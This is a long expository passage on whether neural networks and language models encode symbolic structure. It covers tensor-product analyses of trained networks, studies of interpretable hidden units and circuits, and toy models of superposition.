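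In 1990 Chalmers reported a trained network that did something similar with sentences. He used Jordan Pollack's method, in which a network with 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units learns to reproduce its input. The input consists of three items of 13 units each, which the hidden units compress into a code the size of one item. The network can therefore take the code as input again and encode a tree level by level. Chalmers trained it on 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their passive counterparts, such as "Michael is loved by John", with five possible words for each of the subject, verb and object. The network could reconstruct each of these sentences from its code.

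He then trained a second network, with 13 units in each of its three layers, to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive. After training on 75 pairs, it correctly transformed all 50 of the remaining sentences, and another network did equally well from passive to active. A table of memorised associations would not have handled the new sentences. Chalmers concluded that networks can process structure without implementing a classical algorithm, which has to extract the constituents first.

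The result counts strongly against Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that such processing is impossible, but it is a small one. The network that made the codes had been trained on all 250 sentences, so only the step from active to passive was new. Chalmers also reports no analysis of the second network's hidden units, which might have separated out the subject and the object. Lormand maintained that neither this example nor Smolensky's and van Gelder's refuted Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *On being systematically connectionist*, noted that no major classicist had conceded in print that connectionists had found a non-classical explanation.

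### Searching for tensor products in trained networks

Smolensky designed his codes by hand, but he also raised the possibility that networks could learn to use them. In 1990 he thought existing learning procedures were too weak to produce representations of language. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, looked for tensor products in networks that nobody had designed to have them.

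Their method, DISCOVER, is easiest to follow on a recurrent network that reads a list of letters one at a time and has to write it in reverse. The encoder half of the network compresses the list into a single vector, and the decoder half writes the answer from that vector alone, so the vector must record which letters were in the list and where. The researchers trained ten copies, all of which scored 100% on lists they had not seen.

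They then trained a second model to imitate the encoder. For every list, this model computes

W(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*,

where *f*ᵢ is the vector for the letter, *r*ᵢ the vector for its role, and ⊗ the tensor product. The matrix W can stretch and rotate the result and *b* shifts it, because a network might hold a tensor product in coordinates that make it unrecognisable unit by unit. Training adjusts these vectors, W and *b* until the output is as close as possible to the encoder's. Finally, the researchers gave the imitation to the original decoder in place of the real vector. The approximation accuracy is the share of lists for which the decoder still writes the whole answer correctly.

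The experimenters have to say in advance what the roles are. They tried five schemes, shown here for the list Q M Z C.

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right to left | fourth from the end | third from the end | second from the end | last |
| Bidirectional | first and fourth from the end | second and third from the end | third and second from the end | fourth and last |
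| Neighbours | between the start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and the end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

With bidirectional roles, the approximation was at least 99.98% accurate for all ten copies. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well and left-to-right roles did poorly, which makes sense for a network that has to start from the end. Bag-of-words roles, which ignore order, also did poorly.

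Success was not guaranteed, because a tensor product representation has to satisfy strict constraints. With left-to-right roles, for instance, the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS must equal the vector for VMZ, and nothing in a recurrent network's construction ensures this. The number of adjustable parameters does not explain the result, since the neighbour scheme, which Rumelhart and McClelland used for the sounds of verbs in 1986, has 729 possible roles, compared with 21 for the bidirectional scheme, and did worse.

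McCoy and his co-authors repeated the analysis with four kinds of network on three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and interleaving letters from its two ends. Bidirectional roles had an average accuracy above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations. The exception was 97.3%, for reversing lists with a transformer whose decoder could see only one vector. The researchers built this network because ordinary transformers are less informative. They have a vector for each letter and probably stored just that letter in it. As a check, the researchers also trained networks to put lists in alphabetical order, which makes the original order irrelevant. A bag of words approximated these networks well, so the method does not find order in every network that handles letters.

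### Seven language models

In a language model, the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence can take in information from everything before it, although the model is not designed to compress a sentence into one vector. McCoy and colleagues studied this vector in seven models with public weights: GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-14b, Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b. They first trained a separate small transformer to reconstruct the preceding words from the full stop's vector. It always reproduced simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" word for word. It typically did the same for lists of three to five nouns more than 85% of the time, and for complex sentences more than half the time.

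Tensor products with suitable roles could replace the full stop's vector. Subject, verb and object roles gave perfect accuracy on the simple sentences, and bidirectional roles did about as well as the real vectors on the lists. On the complex sentences, roles based on word order did much better than roles based on grammar, so the full stop's vector seems to encode mainly word order.

This experiment shows that the structure is there, but the small transformer used it, not the language model. The researchers therefore turned to GPT-OSS, a model from OpenAI, and had it do arithmetic and syllogisms, execute short pieces of computer code, and perform three kinds of grammatical rewriting, including active to passive. At all 25 layers, they replaced the model's vectors for the changeable part of the input with tensor products, and the model produced its answer from these. The best role scheme assumed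 that each word's vector holds information about that word and all the earlier ones, with roles specific to the task, such as "subject noun, as recorded at the object's adjective". On every task, average accuracy with the substitutes was within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own.

### Moving a word to another role

A tensor product representation is a sum, so we can change one constituent by subtracting its vector and adding another. To turn QMZ into QMU, we subtract the vector for Z in third place and add the one for U in third place. This changes every number in the pattern. McCoy and his co-authors made such edits to the vectors of trained networks, using constituent vectors from their imitations of those networks. In the letter networks that pack a list into one vector, nearly all the edits had the intended effect.

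In GPT-OSS they also moved words from one role to another. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vectors for "polite" as the object's adjective and added those for "polite" as the subject's adjective. The model then rewrote the sentence as if the original had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to put past-tense sentences into the present, these moves succeeded 98% of the time for adjectives, 95.8% for relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases. Moving a relative clause sometimes requires its verb to change from singular to plural, and the model made that change. Across 31 types of edit on the six tasks, the average success rate was 90.3%.

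The edits appear to do more than shift a word's place in the order. Edits that respected sentence structure worked well, whereas edits that respected linear order but ignored structure mostly failed. GPT-OSS also has no built-in position vectors in its activations, so the edits can't have worked by altering those.

These experiments bear on the objection that imaginary constituents cannot cause anything. If we count something as a cause when changing it alone predictably changes the outcome, then "polite" in the role of subject adjective is a cause of what GPT-OSS writes, even though no group of units is set aside for it. Fodor and McLaughlin could insist that the activations produce all the effects, but the same is true of the ink in a written A, and nobody concludes that the letter has no effect.

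### Pairings the analysis had not met

A network might pass all these tests without combining fillers and roles. It could have an unrelated vector for each pairing, such as one for cats as subject and another for cats as object, and DISCOVER might have learned them all. McCoy and colleagues tested this by withholding some pairings from the imitation model, such as C in third place, and then having it encode lists that contained them. If the network had an arbitrary vector for each pairing, the imitation could not work out the missing ones. With three missing pairings in a list, the best strategy would be to guess the order of the three leftover letters, which is right one time in six.

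Accuracy was well above this baseline for all the letter networks except the transformer on the interleaving task. It also exceeded the baseline for the full stops in all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. DISCOVER correctly failed the test on networks built to have unrelated vectors. The vectors for a word in different roles therefore share something, which Fodor and McLaughlin thought a connectionist could achieve only by accident.

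The researchers withheld the pairings only from the imitation, however. The network under study had been trained on all of them, so the test concerns how a network encodes familiar combinations, not how it handles new ones. In a 2020 experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object. McCoy and his co-authors suggest that training may arrange the vectors for familiar pairings in a regular way without enabling the network to produce the right vector for an unfamiliar one.

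### One code behind several methods

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that tensor products explain why several other methods for studying networks work. One example is analogy by vector arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". If a network represents lists as tensor products, then changing the second number from 1 to 5 always adds the same vector, whatever the other numbers are. That vector is the difference between the fillers 5 and 1, multiplied by the second role. In recurrent networks trained to copy or reverse lists of six numbers, analogies built this way picked out the right list 99.2% of the time.

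The same reasoning applies to linear probes, which are classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a pattern, such as the subject of a sentence. Unbinding reads the filler of a role, so Zhang and McCoy computed probes from their tensor products without training them as classifiers. For sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", these did about as well as trained probes, both in language models and in models made to produce sentence vectors. All the computed probes for a model use the same set of filler vectors, so the probes for subjects and objects differ only in the role they unbind. This suggests that "actor" has the same vector as subject and as object. Zhang and McCoy make a similar case for the directions found by sparse autoencoders, and for experiments that copy activations from one run of a model to another.

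They also report that the tensor products captured over 90% of the variation in the real vectors for the sentence models, but they give only a lower bound of 60% for the language models. A large part of a full stop's vector may therefore have nothing to do with which word is the subject, verb or object.

### Binding across positions

GPT-OSS also had to bind names to values in the code task. Each problem defined two functions and two lists, named *x* and *y*, and then applied one function to one list. Edits that changed which list the function received succeeded 96% of the time. The matching vectors that Feng and Steinhardt found can serve as tags when the two members of a pair appear at different places in a text, as with the drinks in the cup and the can.

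Adding a tag is simpler than multiplying by a role, but it works only because a transformer has a separate vector for each position. In a single vector, coffee with tag 1 plus tea with tag 2 is the same sum as coffee with tag 2 plus tea with tag 1. With products the two sums differ, as AB and BA do in the table. A model that has to gather both pairs at one position, as it does at a full stop, therefore needs something more like a tensor product.

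The tags seem to depend partly on the order in which entities and attributes appear. Qin Dai, Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui (2024) found that a small part of the activation space records this order, and that altering it makes a model attach an entity to a different attribute. In 2026 Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger reported that this mechanism becomes unreliable when a text contains many pairs, particularly for those in the middle. Models then also rely on the content of the pair. Asked who loves pie, a model can find Ann through "pie" as well as through her place in the list. A classical program that stored the pairs in memory would need only one of these methods and would be no less reliable in the middle of the list.

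McCoy's group found signs of the same spread across positions, with a word's identity encoded mostly at its own position and its relations to other words encoded at many. When they changed a word's identity, editing only the vectors at the word's own position worked almost as well as editing every vector expected to encode it. When they moved a word to a new role, editing only those vectors worked much less well.

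### What the method leaves open

Because the experimenters supply the roles, DISCOVER can confirm a guess about a network's code but can't find a code that nobody has thought of. In 2020 Soulos and colleagues used a version in which the model forms its own roles, but the 2026 study did not. A successful scheme can also contain information that the network doesn't use. If a network used only left-to-right positions, bidirectional roles would still imitate it perfectly, since they include those positions. Several other ways of combining vectors by multiplication, called vector symbolic architectures, are special cases of the formula with W, so a good fit does not show which of them a network uses.

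More important for the old dispute, DISCOVER describes a code but not how the network produces or uses it. McCoy and his co-authors do not claim that a transformer ever multiplies a filler by a role. They compare their work to describing the structure of a finished feather without explaining how feathers grow.

### Whether this vindicates the classicist, Smolensky or both

These results give classicism considerable support. Networks trained on raw text appear to have developed representations with constituents, which Fodor and Pylyshyn said a mind must have, though nobody designed them to. On Aydede's definition of a symbol system, GPT-OSS is a fair candidate, at least for these tasks. Griffiths and colleagues expected such networks to fall somewhere between implementing symbol systems and making symbols unnecessary, and these results shift the evidence towards implementation.

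The constituents are products added together on shared units, as Smolensky proposed in 1990, and are not classical constituents in Fodor and McLaughlin's sense. Smolensky's 1988 coffee example fits less well, because the filler vectors here stay the same from role to role, and context enters through the role and the other terms of the sum.

McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's limitivism, the view that networks come close to being symbol systems but are not exact ones. They cite the edits, which worked only 90% of the time, but some of the failures could be due to errors in the estimated vectors or the wrong choice of roles. The complex sentences provide better evidence. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the small transformer reconstructed 71% of the sentences from the model's real full-stop vectors, but 96% from the tensor products that imitated them. The researchers conclude that the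 real vectors realise a symbolic structure imperfectly and that the imitations remove the imperfections.

A classicist could read this differently. The full stop's vector also has to help the model predict the next word, so it may hold a good deal of information unrelated to reconstructing the sentence. The symbolic part could then be exact, with the imitation leaving out only this other information. The two readings differ on whether the remainder plays any part in the cognitive processing of the structure itself. On the six tasks it seems to contribute little, since the model performed almost as well without it. But McCoy and his co-authors chose tasks that a short symbolic program could carry out perfectly. Limitivism predicts that the remainder matters most in ordinary language, where meanings shade into each other and exceptions are common, and nobody has yet replaced a model's vectors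 with tensor products on ordinary language.

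## What studies of hidden units have found

McCoy and colleagues looked for structure in whole activity patterns. In an older, simpler kind of study, researchers record one hidden unit's activation over many inputs, look for something that the inputs with high activations have in common, and sometimes remove the unit to see what the network can no longer do. The studies from before 2025 are now of historical interest, since they concern small networks, image classifiers and language models that few people still use, but the questions they raised apply equally to current transformers.

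### Small networks of the 1980s and 1990s

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each. The trees contain 104 facts, such as "Colin has an aunt called Jennifer." Given a person and one of 12 relations, the network had to name the relative. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input showed who belonged to which family. These units fed a layer of only six hidden units, so the network had to find a compact code.

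Hinton could read the meanings of several of the six units that represented each person from their weights. One distinguished the English people from the Italians, another coded generation, and a third coded the branch of the family. These features help the network answer questions it was not trained on. For example, an aunt has the same nationality as her nephew and is one generation older, so his nationality and generation narrow down who she could be. After training on 100 of the facts, the network got all four of the remaining facts right in one run and three in another. Each person was a pattern over six units, as Smolensky's view requires, but some of the units stood for concepts that have ordinary names, rather than for anything finer than a concept.

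Other networks of the time were harder to interpret. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, examined the 80 hidden units of NETtalk. About 20% of them were highly active for any given letter. A few had a clear meaning, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities. They then averaged the hidden patterns for each of 79 letter-sound pairings and grouped the averages by distance. Vowels separated completely from consonants. Vowel pairings with the same letter were close together, whereas consonants grouped more by sound. Networks that started from different random weights developed completely different weights but nearly the same groups, so the clusters were more stable than the meanings of individual units.

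*Learning the hidden structure of speech*, by Jeffrey Elman and David Zipser, describes speech networks in which some hidden units matched the distinction between vowels and consonants, and others were sensitive to features outside the standard descriptions of speech.

In 1995 István Berkeley, Michael Dawson and colleagues found more order inside single units. They trained a network to classify 576 simple logical arguments by type and to judge whether each was valid. For each hidden unit, they plotted its activation for each argument as a dot. The dots often fell into separate bands, and the arguments in a band shared properties, such as a particular logical connective. A unit could thus carry several meanings, one for each range of activation. The network's units had a bell-shaped response, so they were most active when their total input was near a set value. NETtalk's units became more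 active as their input grew, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

### Units and random directions in image classifiers

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues collected the held-out images that most activated individual hidden units in image classifiers. The images for each unit usually had something visible in common, as earlier studies had found. But the top images for random directions in the same layer looked just as closely related. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activity patterns rather than in the individual units.

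*Network Dissection* (2017), by David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues, seemed to show the opposite. They used more than 60,000 images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. For each unit, they found the image regions where the strongest 0.5% of its activations occurred. They divided the area that these regions shared with a concept's marked pixels by the total area the two covered, and counted the unit as a detector for that concept if the result was above 0.04. They then rotated the axes of a layer, making each new axis a mixture of the old units. The number of different concepts with a detector fell steadily as the rotation grew, and a full random rotation left well under half of them. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer's weights can undo it, so the units must have matched human concepts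 better than random directions do.

The two groups measured different things. Szegedy and his colleagues asked whether a person could see a common theme in a few top images, and a direction that responds to several kinds of thing can easily pass that test. Suppose each image contains a dog, a car or a tree in some amount between 0 and 1, and a direction's value is that amount multiplied by 1 for dogs, 0.6 for cars and 0.4 for trees. Only dog images can have a value above 0.6, so the top images all show dogs. But if the three kinds of image are equally common and the amounts are evenly spread, only 48% of the images with a value above 0.3 show dogs.

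Bau and his colleagues compared the responses with labelled pixels and counted how many different concepts had a match, so their method could detect differences of degree that looking at top images would miss. However, the count depends on which concepts were labelled, and a rotated direction might respond consistently to something nobody had labelled. Their result shows that units align better with human categories than random directions do, while Szegedy's shows that a coherent set of top images is weak evidence that a unit is special. Neither result shows whether the rest of the network uses a unit in the way its top images suggest.

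In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues tested how much networks rely on individual units by removing them. They measured a unit's selectivity for a class of images as (*m* − *o*)/(*m* + *o*), where *m* is its average activation for the class it responds to most and *o* is its average for all the other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. Removing highly selective units reduced overall accuracy no more than removing unselective ones. Removing units also did more damage to networks that had memorised randomly labelled images than to networks that had learned patterns that generalise.

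Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied the same year that overall accuracy hides the effect, because removing a selective unit could badly damage performance on one or a few classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, losing all accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In 2020 Matthew Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, which cut one network's selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering its accuracy. A network can therefore rely on selective units for particular classes, but a network can also do the same task with much less selective units.

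### Neurons in language models before 2025

In 2015 and 2016, researchers inspecting recurrent language networks by hand found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The best-known example came in 2017, when Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The reviews were not labelled as favourable or unfavourable, but one unit tracked the difference. A threshold on that unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a high or low value, the network generated favourable or hostile reviews.

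Information about sentiment was also spread across units other than this "sentiment neuron", which had looked like a clear case of one unit for one concept. In 2019 Donnelly and Roegiest found that removing this neuron from the classifier's input hardly changed the accuracy, and that 100 randomly chosen units did better than the sentiment neuron alone. The generation experiment still shows that the unit affects what the network writes.

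In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the inspection of neurons. They showed GPT-4 text excerpts that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and asked it for a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts. The score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so perfect predictions would score 1. Of the explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the model, just over 1,000, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more, and most scored poorly. A low score could mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, that GPT-4 missed it, or that GPT-4 predicted badly from a good explanation. Jing Huang, Christopher Potts and colleagues found many errors even in the explanations GPT-4 was most confident about, and little or no evidence that the neurons had the effects those explanations implied.

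Also in 2023, Wes Gurnee, Neel Nanda and colleagues started with concepts and looked for neurons that represented them. They trained classifiers to detect more than 100 features, each from only a few neurons, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many features, such as particular word pairs, with combinations of neurons that also responded to other things. Middle layers contained neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties of the context, such as whether the text was in French.

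By then many researchers had concluded that most neurons were too mixed to interpret, and had begun training separate networks to find more meaningful directions. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have partly reversed this judgement.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a model needs for a simple task. After "The athlete that the managers", Llama 3.1 8B should score "like" higher than "likes". The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributes to this difference in scores, kept the most influential neurons, and fixed all the others at their average activations. The faithfulness of the remaining circuit is the share of the original difference that remains. If the full model scores the correct verb 4 points higher and the model with every neuron fixed scores both verbs equally,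 a circuit that scores the correct verb 3.8 points higher has a faithfulness of 0.95. The researchers also fixed the circuit's neurons and left the others alone, which should eliminate the difference.

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. Circuits made of learned dictionary features were no smaller at the same level of faithfulness. The attention layers keep running throughout, so the result does not show that the 200 neurons do the task by themselves.

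Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons for this question. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer as expected, but scaling the group for states in general left it unchanged. One neuron, described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, could by itself switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

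These results only partly support localists. The "Dallas" group consists of one neuron that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas, so Dallas has no neuron of its own. The model seems to represent Dallas with units that have broader or different meanings, much as Hinton and colleagues' overlapping zones locate a dot. The explanation also leaves out the other 234 neurons in the circuit, and Arora and colleagues admit that such circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

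Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that features used as an alternative to neurons often closely match single neurons. A transcoder is a wide network that learns to imitate one of the small networks in a transformer while using only a few of its features at a time. In 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many features had nearly the same input and output weights as a single neuron. In late layers, these features accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. They were also the most likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

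Feucht and colleagues traced two-number addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, whose activations vary periodically with the numbers being added. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the transcoder features that match these neurons, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. They have a definite meaning, but a person adding two numbers does not think about periodic functions, so these neurons are close to what Smolensky expected of single units.

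Shabalin and Piotrowski also report a case in which a concept is better described by a pattern across several neurons than by a single neuron. When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", it activated three neurons in one layer, each of which also responded to other things. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons matched "red" more cleanly.

### Models trained with sparse weights

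Another approach is to train the model so that its units are readable from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units. The researchers wrote 20 small tasks and searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could perform each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

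One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using two neurons. The first responds to any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the prediction.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new error is much stronger evidence than a plausible description of a neuron. But the sparse models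 are small, some of their units still have several meanings, and they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

Jacob Drori replied in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that the search for circuits can find things that are not there. He repeated the main experiment with small models trained on simple stories, and he too usually got smaller circuits from the sparse models. He then invented a nonsense task, in which the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 components that did this more than 95% of the time, although nothing in training would have taught the model to do it. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 components.

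Some units also changed their meaning once Drori removed the rest of the network. One responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the extracted circuit. In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Many of the extracted circuits failed whenever both people had the same gender, whereas the full model still answered correctly 81% of the time. As Drori points out, these results are evidence against the search procedure, not against training with sparse weights. They also don't affect the prediction about long lists, which Gao and colleagues confirmed in the full model.

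One commenter on Drori's post suspected, without having checked, that the recent work on neurons had the same problem. Removing many components at once can produce almost any result if their effects cancel. Arora and colleagues' method is less prone to this because it ranks neurons by their estimated influence in the intact model instead of searching for the set that scores best.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights on a model's ordinary text rather than on chosen tasks. They set one weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the change in predictions, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.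 They then repeated the test on ten more stretches of text.

| Model | Weights that pass on one new text | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude zero weights. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description that passes. Sparsity also seems to help less when it is imposed after training. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from a trained vision transformer made its weights more modular, but the circuits for recognising particular classes were no smaller as a share of the remaining weights.

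### Three ways to misread a unit

Researchers can misinterpret a hidden unit by looking only at the examples that activate it most strongly, by assuming that the network uses whatever the unit responds to, and by overlooking how much their findings depend on the choice of axes.

In language models, the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead about what it represents. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early transformer. A neuron's top sentences from one collection of texts often had a clear theme, but those from another collection had a different one. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but that neurons were noticeably harder to interpret over the full range of activations. Their results also suggest that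 strong activations matter most to the model's predictions. When they kept only the strongest activations in a layer and added one trained linear correction, the predictions stayed closer to the original model's than with a transcoder. A claim about a neuron can therefore be sound if it is explicitly limited to high activations.

A unit can respond reliably to something the network does not use it for, as Bowers and colleagues found when removing some of the letter units they studied had no effect. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that an automatic explanation of a unit only predicts when the unit is active. Changing the activation shows what the unit does, but only for the kinds of prompt the researchers tried.

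Researchers can also mistake the presence of information for selectivity. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that could detect 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neurons distinguished text containing the phrase from text without it with an average score of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the chosen neuron's strongest activation almost never fell on the phrase itself, compared with 75.6% of the time for the transcoder features. A classifier can apparently exploit small differences in the activation of a neuron that mainly responds to something else.

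The choice of axes can greatly change the result. A transformer's non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons' own axes matter to the computation. The entries of the layer's output each mix many neurons and have no such role. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many units to build a circuit from the output entries as from the neurons. They argue that neurons had looked worse than dictionary features partly because earlier studies tested the output entries instead.

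Bills and colleagues compared neurons with other directions in one layer of a GPT-2 model. Explanations of randomly chosen neurons scored 0.15 on average and explanations of random directions scored 0.06, consistent with Network Dissection's finding that units are easier to interpret than random directions. When they repeatedly adjusted the directions to make them easier to explain, the average rose to 0.72. Some directions are thus much easier to describe than the neurons, but because the search selected them for this, the score alone cannot show that the network uses them.

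## Superposition and why one unit responds to unrelated things

Researchers who inspect trained networks often find polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. A unit in an image classifier might be active for both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such units fit poorly with Smolensky's view, because he expected a single unit to stand for something finer than a concept, and cats and cars may share no such finer property. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that units become polysemantic when a network represents more things than it has units. They studied the idea in very small networks trained on invented data. Researchers still study such networks, and the idea guides much of the search for concepts inside language models.

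### Features as directions

The superposition hypothesis rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which combines two claims. The first, decomposability, is that we can describe a network's activity in terms of features that we can understand independently of one another. The second, linearity, is that each feature has a fixed direction, and that an activity pattern is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The features may be complicated functions of the input, since only the step from features to pattern has to be linear. One reason to expect linearity is that a unit in the next layer takes a dot product of its weights with the activity pattern, so it can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature is a direction.

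Martin Wattenberg and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of legal Othello moves. A small non-linear network could read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white, but a linear classifier could not, which counted against the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. Chris Olah, one of Elhage's co-authors, suggested that the model might be using other features. Neel Nanda then found, as he reports in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' work, that the model plays both sides and represents each square as "mine" or "my opponent's". A linear classifier could read these features, and editing the activations along their directions made the model play legal moves for the edited board. This confirmed a risky prediction of the hypothesis, but the episode also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute, because a failed search for a direction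 may only mean that the researchers looked for the wrong feature.

Polysemantic units can exist even in a network with enough units to give each feature its own. Suppose a network represents four shapes and four colours on eight units, giving each feature a direction at right angles to the others. If the directions line up with the units, each unit stands for one shape or one colour. If the directions are rotated so that every unit takes part in every feature, later layers can still read each feature perfectly. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition only for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions.

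### A network with too few units

Their main network takes a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix of weights W squeezes the list into *m* hidden units, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and the network rebuilds the list with the same weights:

h = W*x*

*x*′ = ReLU(WᵀW*x* + *b*)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of directions. To estimate a feature, the network takes the dot product of the hidden pattern with that feature's direction, adds a bias *b*, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with errors on more important features weighted more heavily.

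Without the ReLU, the best solution gives the *m* most important features directions at right angles and drops the rest. Any further feature would overlap with the others, and the interference would add more error than representing the feature would remove. The ReLU removes some interference. If two features have opposite directions, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), either one alone produces −1 at the other's output, which the ReLU changes to 0. Reconstruction fails only when both are present, because their directions cancel.

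In the example with five features and two hidden units, the solution depended on sparsity. When every feature was always present, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth. At 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

### The pentagon

The pentagon consists of five vectors of length 1, spaced 72° apart. The dot product is cos 72°, or 0.309, for two neighbours and cos 144°, or −0.809, for two non-neighbours. Setting every bias to −0.309 exactly removes the interference from one active neighbour. The table shows the network's estimates when the active features have a value of 1.

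| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (non-neighbours) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, it is recovered at 0.69 and no other feature appears. When two neighbours are active, each raises the other by 0.309, which cancels the bias, so both are recovered at 1. When two non-neighbours are active, both are lost because 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 is negative, and the feature between them falsely appears. This last case is a small example of the superposition catastrophe that localists described.

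The trained networks also had a negative bias, which was offset by longer directions. With directions 20% longer and a bias of −0.447, the network returns exactly 1 for a single active feature with a value of 1, but returns 1.45 for each of two neighbouring features that are active together at that value.

Whether the scheme's errors are worth accepting depends on how sparse the features are. Suppose each of the five features is either 0 or 1 and all are equally important. The alternative to the unit-length pentagon is to store two features perfectly and always guess the average value for the other three. If each feature is present 10% of the time, the total squared error averages 0.12 for the pentagon and 0.27 for the alternative. If each is present half the time, the errors are 1.47 and 0.75. The pentagon does better at 10% because two or more features are present together in only 8% of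 cases, and half of the possible pairs are harmless neighbours. At 50%, two or more are present in 81% of cases.

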